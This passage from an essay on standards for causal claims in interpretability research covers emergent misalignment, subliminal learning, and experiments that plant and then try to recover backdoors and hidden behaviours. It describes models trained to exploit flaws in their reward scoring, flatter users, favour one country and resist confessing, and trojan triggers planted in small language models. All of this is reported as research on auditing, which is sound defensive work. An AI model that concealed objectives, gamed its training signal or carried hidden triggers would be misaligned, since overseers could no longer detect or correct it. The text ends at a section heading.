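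Most of the evidence across model families comes from repeating the search for features in each model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for changed features in four open-weight models. Features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* reports similar features, including villain personas, in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. These results support the claim that persona features of some kind exist in several families. However, people or automated labelers judge which features are of the same kind, so the match is looser than one shown by successfully moving a feature from one model to another.

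Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is stable enough to test whether its mechanism transfers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models permanently, but that this mostly reflected the length of the responses in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned again. The paper also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. Nadaf replies that the length problem was in data made for that study, and that the study's internal comparisons were correlations, with no intervention. The reply is fair on those points, but Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who report that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across open-weight models, and nobody can test whether a mechanism transfers to a model that never shows the behavior.

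### Translating a direction between models

To move a direction between unrelated models, experimenters need to translate it. They can run both models on the same texts, record activations a from the first and b from the second, and fit a matrix W so that Wa ≈ b. A direction v in the first model then becomes Wv in the second. W need not be square, so this works for models of different sizes.

This can look like transfer when it is really a new search. Suppose v is the difference between model A's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and the texts used to fit W include both kinds of answer. Write A₁ and A₀ for model A's two averages and B₁ and B₀ for model B's. If the map fits well,

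Wv = W(A₁ − A₀) ≈ B₁ − B₀

The translated direction is almost exactly what the experimenter would have found by averaging model B's own activations. Steering with it may work perfectly, but this shows only that B has such a direction of its own. A more informative experiment would fit W on texts without misaligned answers, so that the map can't learn the direction from them. It should also translate directions for unrelated features and repeat the procedure with a random, untrained model in place of A, since Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps succeeded even on such models.

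### Subliminal learning and the shared starting point

*Subliminal learning* shows how much can depend on the host. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a "teacher" model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, that generates unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers sometimes acquires the obsession. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and Qwen2.5-7B, and others have since found it in a small Gemma model.

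A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point would matter. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and a small change Δ then gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that says how the outputs on the training material respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, its weights change by

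s = ηJᵀJΔ

and the dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

s·Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the material is about. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives also differ, and the dot product can have either sign. The numbers would then carry information that only a model with nearly the same weights can use.

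The calculation is only a rough guide to the experiments. It assumes a small change to the teacher's weights, but in many experiments the teacher gets its trait from a prompt. It also applies equally to training all the weights and to training an adapter, so it cannot be the whole explanation if the effect depends on low-rank adapters, as the title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* claims.

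Transmission also does not have to be specific to one trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that traits form clusters and that related traits share some of the signal. The student tends to recover similar traits together early in training, and the effects become more distinct later. An experimenter who tests only for the teacher's trait could mistake a shift toward a whole cluster for the transfer of one trait.

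Subliminal learning is also a reason for caution about the emergent-misalignment results. Two fine-tunes of the same base model start with the same weights and nearly the same derivatives, so they may change in similar ways for reasons specific to that base. Success in ten fine-tunes of Qwen would therefore be weaker evidence that a mechanism transfers than success in ten separately pretrained models, each fine-tuned once.

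### A scorecard for emergent misalignment

The candidate here is a persona direction, feature or subspace. The necessity and transfer rows also include the attention heads, a separate candidate, for comparison.

| Criterion | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The toxic-persona feature separated misaligned from aligned fine-tunes in the main comparison, but also rose in some models that passed the test | Met, with carriers |
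| Isolation | Removing the subspace during training also removed the narrow lesson, and several features control the behavior | Not met |
| Necessity | Removing directions or heads after fine-tuning eliminated between about a third and three quarters of the misaligned answers | Partly met |
| Sufficiency | Adding the subspace or feature produced misaligned answers and random vectors did not, but the mix of bad behaviors differed | Met for the overall rate, not for the full pattern |
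| Recovery | Nobody planted the persona features, and the researchers who found them knew what behavior to look for | Not tested |
| Transfer to another fine-tune | Heads worked across three advice fine-tunes, but a direction from code made a medical fine-tune worse | Met for similar training data only |
| Transfer to another seed | Some effects held across three fine-tuning seeds, with no new pretraining runs | Barely tested |
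| Transfer to another size or family | Searches found similar features again, and a direct move had a weak effect between models with shared pretraining | Met for the kind of mechanism, not for the same object |

Nadaf's ablation supports the claim that, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned on harmful advice, removing the persona subspace while the model writes its answers eliminates about a third of the broad misalignment on 83 test prompts. The general claim that "a misaligned persona causes emergent misalignment" goes beyond this evidence.

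## Planting a backdoor and recovering it

Between them, studies of emergent misalignment tested every criterion except recovery, which they couldn't test because nobody had planted the persona features. To test recovery, researchers plant a behavior in a model organism and check whether an auditor who doesn't know what they planted can identify it.

Recovering a planted backdoor tests whether the auditor's method can detect a behavior that the researchers know is there. It resembles the last of Koch's steps, but the laboratory that grew *Helicobacter pylori* from Marshall's biopsies was relying on its culture method to find out whether the bacterium was present. A closer comparison is a spiked sample, to which a laboratory adds a known amount of a substance to check that its test works.

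A match supports the method only if five premises hold:

1. The planting worked. The model shows the behavior on the intended inputs and not on others, and the training did no other damage.
2. The researchers know what they planted.
3. The auditor doesn't know, and can't infer it from traces that only the planting would leave.
4. The standard for a match is strict enough that a wrong answer would fail.
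5. A method that finds planted behaviors will also find behaviors that arose in ordinary training.

### Behavior, trigger or mechanism

Whether researchers know what they planted depends on what the auditor is supposed to recover. The marigold model has three possible answers.

| What the auditor looks for | Correct answer | Does the person who planted it know? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The model sometimes places landmarks in Rome that are elsewhere | Yes |
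| Trigger | The word "marigold" | Yes, though other inputs may also work |
| Mechanism | The weights and activations that turn "marigold" into "Rome" | No |

An auditor can recover a backdoor's behavior, trigger or mechanism without recovering the others. Someone who happens to include "marigold" in a prompt may notice the wrong answer without suspecting the word, and an auditor who identifies both by prompting has still learned nothing about the model's internal parts. Fine-tuning examples specify only the model's outputs, so researchers don't know the mechanism in advance and can judge a proposed one only by intervening on it.

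One way to know a network's true mechanism is to write it by hand. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program in the language RASP into the weights of a transformer that carries it out, so the programmer knows which part performs which step. Writing enough programs for a proper test is slow, so Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried having language models write them. GPT-4-turbo, with 20 worked examples and five attempts per program, got 57 of 101 right, and people had to write the rest. The final collection has 121 programs with their compiled networks. InterpBench, another collection, uses networks that are trained rather than compiled, under constraints that make chosen parts carry out the steps of a known circuit.

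Miller and colleagues used compiled networks to show that three circuit searches had been scored against an incorrect circuit, which nobody could have established in an ordinary model. But a compiled network contains only the redundancy its author wrote into it, and *Tracr* concedes that researchers will probably never compile a full language model. Compiled networks are therefore an easy test, and a search that passes may still fail in a model where features overlap and backup heads take over.

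### Removing a backdoor and putting it back

An early experiment followed most of Koch's cycle in a trained model. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on text in which 3% of the passages were poisoned with a three-word trigger phrase followed by a highly toxic sentence. According to a separate classifier, the average probability that the model's output was toxic was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it.

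Mean ablation pointed to the early feed-forward blocks. Lamparth and Reuel removed the blocks in layers 2 and 3 and put a much simpler replacement in their place:

f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂·h)a₂

Here h is the vector entering the block, a₁ and a₂ are the two main directions along which the block's outputs vary, and σ₁ and σ₂ are strengths that the experimenters chose. They then put the same kind of replacement into a GPT-2 Medium model that had never had the backdoor.

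| Model | Change to blocks 2 and 3 | Toxicity with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | None | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | Mean ablation | 0.12 |
| Backdoored | Simple replacement | 0.19 |
| Never backdoored | None | 0.00 |
| Never backdoored | Simple replacement | 0.03 |
| Never backdoored | Simple replacement, plus edited embeddings for the trigger | 0.06 |

The necessity share of the two blocks is 0.17/0.29, or 0.59. The replacement restored 0.07 of the lost 0.17, though it was much simpler than the blocks. But the result depended on the chosen strengths, and other strengths lowered toxicity to 0.07 instead of raising it.

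The sufficiency share is only 0.10, or 0.21 with the edited embeddings. The embedding edit replaced 40% of the weights representing the trigger's tokens with weights from a curse word, so the model may have been responding partly to something that resembled swearing. Editing the embeddings without changing the blocks would show how much of the effect came from this resemblance.

Ablating block 2 lowered toxicity to 0.16, ablating block 3 lowered it to 0.13, and ablating both lowered it to 0.12. The second ablation added almost nothing, as we would expect if the two blocks were successive steps on one route and the remaining toxicity came through another.

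Lamparth and Reuel also repeated the poisoning with one feed-forward block frozen during training. Freezing block 13, 16 or 22 cut toxicity to between 0.12 and 0.14, about as much as freezing block 2 did, even though ablating blocks that late in the finished model had made little difference. An ablation map therefore shows where the backdoor ended up after one training run, but is a poor guide to which blocks would be needed to implant it in another.

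The experiment has no recovery step, because the people looking for the mechanism had planted the backdoor and knew the trigger. Lamparth and Reuel call their results compelling but "not necessary and sufficient".

### Triggers that work but were not planted

A 2023 competition did withhold triggers from the people searching for them. The announcement, NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), asked participants to find the triggers of *trojans*, another word for backdoors, in a language model. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organizers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 target strings, each in response to any of ten triggers, for 1,000 trojans in all. Participants received every target string and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

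The organizers gave each entry two scores between 0 and 1. The first measured whether the submitted triggers worked, by comparing the model's output with the target string. The second, recall, measured whether the submitted triggers were the planted ones. To compute recall, the organizers matched each planted trigger with the most similar submitted trigger, counted the word sequences the two shared, and averaged the results.

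The winning entry scored 0.987 for triggers that worked and 0.167 for recall, which measures average similarity to the planted triggers. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because any two such sentences share some phrases. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the random score at 0.14, which is 0.027 below the winner's, and states that most recovered triggers did not match the originals. Because recall is an average, it doesn't show exactly how many matched, but a score this close to chance means that most of the winning triggers worked without being the planted ones.

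The search methods explain much of this. Most of them repeatedly changed the words of a candidate trigger to make the target string more likely. Like the trained patches that Makelov and colleagues studied, such a search can reach the output by any route. Participants who started a search from a planted trigger often found a better string nearby. The organizers tried to correct this in the final round but only partly succeeded.

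One team also found that a search went much faster when it started from the planted trigger for a different target, even when the two had nothing visibly in common. This suggests that the trojans shared some machinery, which would be worth tracing with ablations.

Comparison with the naive model could remove some of the false answers. Suppose a search of the marigold model finds that "gladiators and gelato" makes it answer "Rome". If the phrase also works on M0, it exploits an ordinary association rather than the backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) similarly warns that a trigger search has to exclude words that naturally go with the target response. It also notes that none of the earlier searches it reviews had demonstrated recovery of the true trigger, and claims to demonstrate it with its own method.

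Whether the difference matters depends on the auditor's purpose. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can produce a dangerous string needs only one trigger that works. Unintended triggers can mislead a developer who wants to remove the backdoor, because training the model to resist every phrase the search found could leave "marigold" still working. Participants also knew the exact target strings, which real auditors usually don't. Maloyan and colleagues add that theoretical work suggests some backdoors may be impossible to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions, though this has so far been demonstrated only for toy models.

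### Auditors who look for a hidden behavior

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which auditors had to find the behavior itself. They trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers during training, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded teams found the objective. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Such a game is also hard to repeat, because auditors who know the answer can't play again.

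Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behavior in two ways: fine-tuning on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with that behavior. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

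The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if a grading model judged that at least one described the planted behavior. This standard is lenient because a run could succeed with nine wrong guesses.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text rather than in the chat format. Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best prompting tools. Steering toward "honesty" lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

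Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behavior. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for models that had learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession to 22.2% for models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. In the latter group, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

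Some successes may have come from traces of the training data. The plain-text tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models, and continuing a document is what those models had been trained to do. Another tool prompted the model to write the user's next message. The model that was kind only to Anthropic researchers invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated such users. A model that acquired the same favoritism gradually in ordinary training might not produce that clue.

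Even a genuine success recovers the behavior, and sometimes the trigger, but not the mechanism. In one group, the agent found a planted hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see features from a sparse autoencoder. The agent got a topic from the features and confirmed the behavior by asking about it. Nobody tested whether those features caused the hostility. Two prompting tools that used no features each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

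### Equal behavior, unequal readability

The easier models in AuditBench might have shown their behavior more strongly. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (July 2026) controlled for this. They trained 61 small models, with about a billion parameters each, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until nearly all versions showed the quirk about equally often.

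They then applied four tools that work on activations, including an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They found large differences between versions of the same quirk, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Reordering the training data had little effect, so the differences were unlikely to be noise from individual runs.

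The most realistic procedure produced the version that was often hardest to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues repeated a late stage of one model's original training with some of the data altered to contain the quirk, so the model learned it alongside everything else. Other versions learned the quirk afterward, in a separate round of fine-tuning.

*Distillation* made quirks even harder to identify. In this method, a quirky "teacher" model writes responses, and a clean "student" model learns from them. The activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in students. The teacher and student always had different base models to avoid subliminal learning. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual fine-tuning data have an unnatural style that leaves a detectable trace in the activations, and that students avoid this by learning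 from the teacher's ordinary prose. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

A common remedy for such marks is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, this made the quirk substantially harder to read in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. The tools also worked better when they could compare the quirky model with its original, which an auditor of a newly released model may not have.

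These results concern how easily a tool can identify a quirk, and do not establish where the quirk's mechanism is. But they make it unsafe to validate a tool only on models trained with a single method. A tool might score well on the seven versions one laboratory happened to make and fail on an eighth with the same behavior.

### Damage to the host

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's other behavior. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two of the cake-baking models, both of which showed the quirk about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. An auditor's success or failure on the second model may be due to this damage.

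Their paper, from October 2026, proposes that researchers check a model organism against its base model in three ways:

- **Installation.** The behavior appears when the trigger is present and stays rare when someone removes only the trigger.
- **Capability.** The model keeps its knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
- **Naturalness.** A judge cannot easily tell its written reasoning from the base model's, and its activations on unrelated text don't reveal the subject of the fine-tuning.

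Wang, Bau and Wallace then planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively, and giving Asian patients low doses. They recommend *direct preference optimization*, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, because it preserved more medical accuracy than fine-tuning on the biased answers alone. They also recommend moving all the trained weights partway back toward their original values. This is the grafting formula of Panigrahi and colleagues with the same γ for every weight.

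For one model with the age bias, reducing γ from 1 (the trained model) to 0.8 left the bias as frequent as before, while the model's other measures moved closer to the base model's. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too rare to meet the threshold. Because the bias and the other measures respond differently to γ, researchers can often reverse some of the unwanted changes from training without losing the behavior.

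They audited all 163 candidate models in which the bias was strong enough, three times each. The auditor, another language model, saw ten biased answers before it began. It found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. When the auditor used prompting alone, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the audited model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. All three interpretability tools helped with the race bias, but steering made the auditor do worse on the age bias.

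The three checks predicted how visible a bias was, but in different directions. Among models with the gender bias, the bias was less visible in those that had kept more of their conversational ability, when a tool translated their activations into words (correlation −0.40). Among models with the race bias, it was more visible in those that had kept more medical accuracy (0.49). Wang, Bau and Wallace point out that these are correlations, and that researchers could over-optimize a model for the checks.

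Realistic organisms are therefore not always harder to read. In the cake, food and submarine models, Wang, Bau and Wallace found that a quirk was easier to read in models that stayed closer to their base, at least with the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into scores for words. Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks were often harder to read if a model learned them during a normal stage of training. These results concern two different aspects of realism, how close the model stays to its base and how it learns the quirk, and a good organism should be realistic in both.

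### Planted behaviors and natural ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. The usual reply is that a positive control needs a known answer. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, a call for entries on image-recognition networks, argues that researchers can check an interpretation of a planted trigger because they know what the trigger is. It calls such tests only "a basic sanity check", since many real faults won't resemble trojans.

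How much the objection matters depends on the kind of organism. In a *constructed* organism, researchers train the behavior directly, as in the marigold model. In a *worst-case* organism, they also try to defeat the auditor, and the AuditBench models with the stronger training against confession are a step toward this. In a *natural* organism, the behavior arises from training that didn't aim at it, as in emergent misalignment.

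If constructed behaviors are easier to find, a tool that misses them will probably miss natural ones too, so a tool's failures are more informative than its successes. Success on a worst-case organism is stronger evidence, but only for the forms of concealment its makers thought of. A natural behavior might be harder to find than either kind of constructed behavior because it is spread across many parts of the model, or easier because nothing trained the model to hide it.

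Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, provide the best evidence for the objection. They looked for unexpected behaviors in ordinary conversations and found their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but "max" was not the largest number it could return. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

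They then showed a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. Opus could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a tool that describes activations in plain language. Opus predicted no better with any of these tools than from the conversation alone, for either of the two models they studied. The result was the same when models from two other companies made the predictions.

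Karvonen and colleagues explain the contrast with earlier audits by noting that narrow fine-tuning often leaves a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. Here, the names "max" and "min" were already in the prompt. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The plain-language tool's outputs did so for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

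However, the experiment changed the task as well as the origin of the behavior. In AuditBench the agent had to discover an unknown behavior, whereas Opus was given the behavior and a possible cause, and could often guess the answer by reading. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving Opus the same prediction task on planted behaviors. If the tools helped there, the origin of the behavior would be the more likely explanation. Karvonen and colleagues also allowed the tools only to read activations, so they did not test ablation or patching, which the necessity and sufficiency criteria depend on.

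The study also weakens the usual reply, because it obtained known answers without planting anything. Editing a prompt and rerunning the model shows which part of the input matters, so natural behaviors can serve as positive controls for recovering a trigger. Positive controls for recovering a mechanism still require compiled or constrained networks.

Planted behaviors remain useful for judging an audit that finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and that the audit would raise a false alarm on 5% of clean models. If the audit detects 58% of hidden behaviors, as the best AuditBench tool did, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to 31%. If it detects only 22%, the average for the hardest group, the probability only falls to 45%. The 5% is an assumption, because AuditBench's success rates don't count false alarms. Measuring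 the false-alarm rate would require auditing models with no planted behavior, without telling the auditor which ones they were.

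## Whether researchers could agree on the criteria

Physicians agreed on the causes of tuberculosis, cholera and many other diseases without ever settling on one version of Koch's postulates. Interpretability researchers are at an earlier stage. They have several competing proposals for judging claims about mechanisms, and they still disagree about which parts of a network those claims should describe.

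### How strictly physicians followed the postulates

According to Gradmann's *Common sense, proper training and sound reasoning*, Koch sometimes believed he had found the cause of a disease without an animal model or a pure culture, although the postulates named after him call for both. Gradmann thinks a set of unstated assumptions stayed constant in Koch's work: each disease has a necessary cause that also largely explains the illness, experimenters can reproduce human diseases in the laboratory, and finding the microbe opens a way to control the disease. Physicians who quoted different versions of the postulates could still agree because they shared these assumptions.

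Interpretability researchers do not yet share a picture of what a mechanism is. They disagree about whether features are directions and whether the right unit is a head, a circuit or a component of the weights, so a common list of criteria would have to specify more than Koch's did.

Koch's loose application of his postulates led him to endorse the wrong cause of influenza. *The Etiology of Southern Cattle Plague*, an early article on Texas fever in cattle, cites his endorsement of the influenza bacillus as evidence that even he no longer insisted on exact fulfillment of the postulates, and it recommends common sense instead. Influenza turned out to be caused by a virus, which the bacillus had only accompanied.

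Fulfilling the postulates did not guarantee a correct conclusion either. Edward Rosenow fulfilled them for his theory that streptococci cause polio, according to the review *The Human Vaginal Bacterial Biota and Bacterial Vaginosis*. His mistake was to define the disease loosely, and a longer list of steps would not have caught it.

Rivers blamed such errors on "blind faith" in the postulates, which had led researchers to neglect the patient's immune system and the evidence from antibody tests. *A Hierarchical Framework for Assessing Transmission Causality of Respiratory Viruses* summarizes the two conditions he proposed for viruses. Investigators must find the virus in patients with some regularity, and they must show that it is there because it causes the disease and not by accident. The first condition is more realistic than Koch's because it allows for cases where nobody finds the virus.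 The second mostly restates the problem, and is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify which experiment would satisfy it.

The postulates have lasted best in plant pathology, where *Importance of Molecular Data to Identify Fungal Plant Pathogens* describes them as the usual test of whether a microbe can damage its host. Plant pathologists can infect as many healthy plants as they like. Researchers who have a model's weights are similarly free to experiment, so the difficulty of experimenting on people is no reason for them to relax their standards.

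### Hill's nine viewpoints

The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill had to judge causes that nobody could test by experiment, such as smoking. In *The environment and disease*, Hill (1965) offered nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. Researchers still use them. For example, *Acute hepatitis of unknown aetiology in children* applies them to three viruses suspected of causing unexplained hepatitis. The last column of this table adds possible counterparts in a language model.

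| Viewpoint | What makes causation more likely | Possible evidence in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | The association is strong | The candidate is far more active when the behavior occurs |
| Consistency | Different observers and methods find it | A second team finds it by another method |
| Specificity | One factor predicts the outcome best | The candidate predicts this behavior better than others |
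| Temporality | The cause comes first | The candidate appears in training before the behavior |
| Gradient | More exposure brings more disease | A larger dose produces more of the behavior |
| Plausibility | A theory explains the effect | Later layers are known to read the candidate's output |
| Coherence | The claim fits other knowledge | The candidate has access to the information it supposedly uses |
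| Experiment | Experiments support the claim | Removing or adding the candidate changes the behavior |
| Analogy | A similar cause is already accepted | Another model has a similar mechanism |

Hill did not think any of his nine viewpoints could prove causation or was indispensable. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes him rejecting "hard and fast rules of evidence". He gave particular weight to similar results reached in quite different ways. Yet *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes epidemiology courses for often teaching his viewpoints as a checklist, with no method for deciding when to tick an item or how to combine the ticks.

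Hill's flexibility makes sense for epidemiologists, who can't assign people to smoke for thirty years, but it would be too lenient for most claims about networks. A candidate mechanism could do well on every viewpoint except experiment and still have no effect on the output, and an experimenter with the weights can test this directly. Hill's emphasis on using different methods does apply to networks, provided the methods don't share a weakness. Zero ablation and directional projection, for instance, can both remove a signal that later layers expect on every input.

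### Two accounts of the same mechanism

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about how small networks carry out group operations, such as working out the combined effect of two reorderings of the same objects. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks using matrices that stand for the reorderings. In 2024 Stander and colleagues explained them using cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that a group can be divided into. The two explanations contradicted each other, yet both papers passed peer review. In 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues brought the two accounts into one framework. Each had been partly right, but their results couldn't be compared directly because the two papers used different experimental methods.

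Shared methods would have made this disagreement easier to see, but the six draft criteria might not have settled it. Two teams can agree on which neurons matter but disagree about what those neurons compute. Removing the neurons, or adding them to another network, supports both accounts equally. The teams need an intervention for which the two accounts predict different outputs, and the criteria don't require one.

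### Six proposals

The proposals differ mainly in whether they require particular experiments or only a fuller report of whatever the researchers did.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, take the second approach. An *identification assumption* is a condition that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. For a patching experiment, one such condition is that the patch did not activate a normally idle pathway. Under their rule, borrowed from econometrics, researchers would state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list the assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

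To show that researchers need the rule, Lin and Liu deliberately chose ten papers for one coder to examine. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Because the papers were chosen deliberately, this result is weak evidence of how common the omission is. Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no such section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. A further check of 20 of the 30 papers also relied on abstracts.

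The coders' rate of disagreement is more informative. Their agreement on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers were judged to offer a performance score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Lin and Liu conclude that current papers are unclear, but their categories may be unclear too. Reviewers at a conference that adopted the rule would have the same trouble applying it.

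Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, asks for experiments in three stages:

1. **Predict.** Researchers derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and check it on models they have not examined.
2. **Intervene.** They change the mechanism at several doses, with controls.
3. **Validate.** They freeze every setting and test whether the claim holds under new conditions.

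Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, which are older and much simpler than transformers. The blind predictions on 300 new networks scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. I find it more encouraging that 13 of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed thresholds set in advance, because a standard that almost every hypothesis passes is useless. However, nobody could pretrain 300 large language models to test one claim. Researchers could fine-tune one base model 300 times, but this would be a weaker test because the resulting models share a starting point.

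In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) concentrates on controls. The experiments tested whether a model, when explaining its answer, draws on the information that produced it. Each multiple-choice question came with a claim that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. This raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models, but no model credited the expert in more than 6.4% of its explanations.

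In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that represented which option the expert had named. Changing the activations along it altered the model's predictions at the start of the explanation. For all three seeds, the effect was larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels and fitted another direction by the same procedure, so that it could not represent the expert's choice. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from the fitting procedure, which the comparison with a random direction had not revealed.

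Eftekharizadeh requires the control to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval. A claim that fails is "not established" rather than false, because the model may use the information in a way the experiment missed. A fourth model did pass on one measure, but the intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts, so Eftekharizadeh reports the pass with this caveat.

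In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose questions for researchers to return to as they learn more. The questions are how much the finding depends on the method of measurement, whether the unit is the right one, whether the model uses the information, what operation the part performs, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same under other conditions.

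The questions about operations and dependence go beyond the six criteria. Hu and colleagues illustrate dependence with a region of the mouse brain that is active on both sides before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered soon afterward, but when they silenced both, activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. The two experiments suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

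The longest list, *Criteria* on the website Mechanistic Validity, sets out 27 conditions in five groups. For example, a part counts as necessary only if at least two ablation methods impair the behavior, and scores must exceed those from both random vectors and an untrained model. The site treats a claim as only as strong as its support in the weakest group. But two of the conditions would count against some true mechanisms. One excludes redundant parts, so it would penalize a circuit with backup heads. The other requires the mechanism to appear in a second model family, which rules out mechanisms specific to one model.

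Lan and colleagues propose a public platform rather than a finished list of criteria. Researchers would use it to post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work, and would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on, so that readers could see which claims are in doubt when an assumption fails.

They give an invented example of an audit in which researchers claim to have found the parts of a model that flag descriptions of heart attacks as urgent. The auditors reproduce the patching results, but notice that the researchers measured only the probability of "urgent". The model has three possible labels, and a patch leaves the logit for "urgent" at 2, raises "not urgent" from 1 to 1.5, and lowers "unclear" from 3 to 1. The probability of "urgent" rises from 24% to 51%, mainly because "unclear" has become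 less likely. But the logit lead of "urgent" over "not urgent", which is the preference that matters to the doctors, has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

| Proposal | Draft criteria it covers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | Requires none, but asks for the assumptions behind whichever the researchers test | A list of assumptions and what would count against each |
| Bugaud | Association, necessity, transfer | Predictions registered in advance |
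| Eftekharizadeh | Association, necessity, sufficiency | Controls fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |
| Hu and colleagues | Association, isolation, necessity, transfer, all as questions | The operation each part performs and how parts depend on one another |
| Mechanistic Validity | All except blind recovery | Checks on the measuring method and on the wording of the claim |
| Lan and colleagues | Isolation, necessity, sufficiency, transfer, as example guidelines | A public record of replications and criticisms |

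Recovery gets the least attention of the criteria. Lan and colleagues suggest first testing a method on networks with known mechanisms, but this differs from asking auditors to find something without telling them what it is. The proposals overlap a fair amount on the other criteria. All six reject the idea that one high score can establish a mechanism, and they differ mostly in how much further evidence they require.

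### Results before mechanisms

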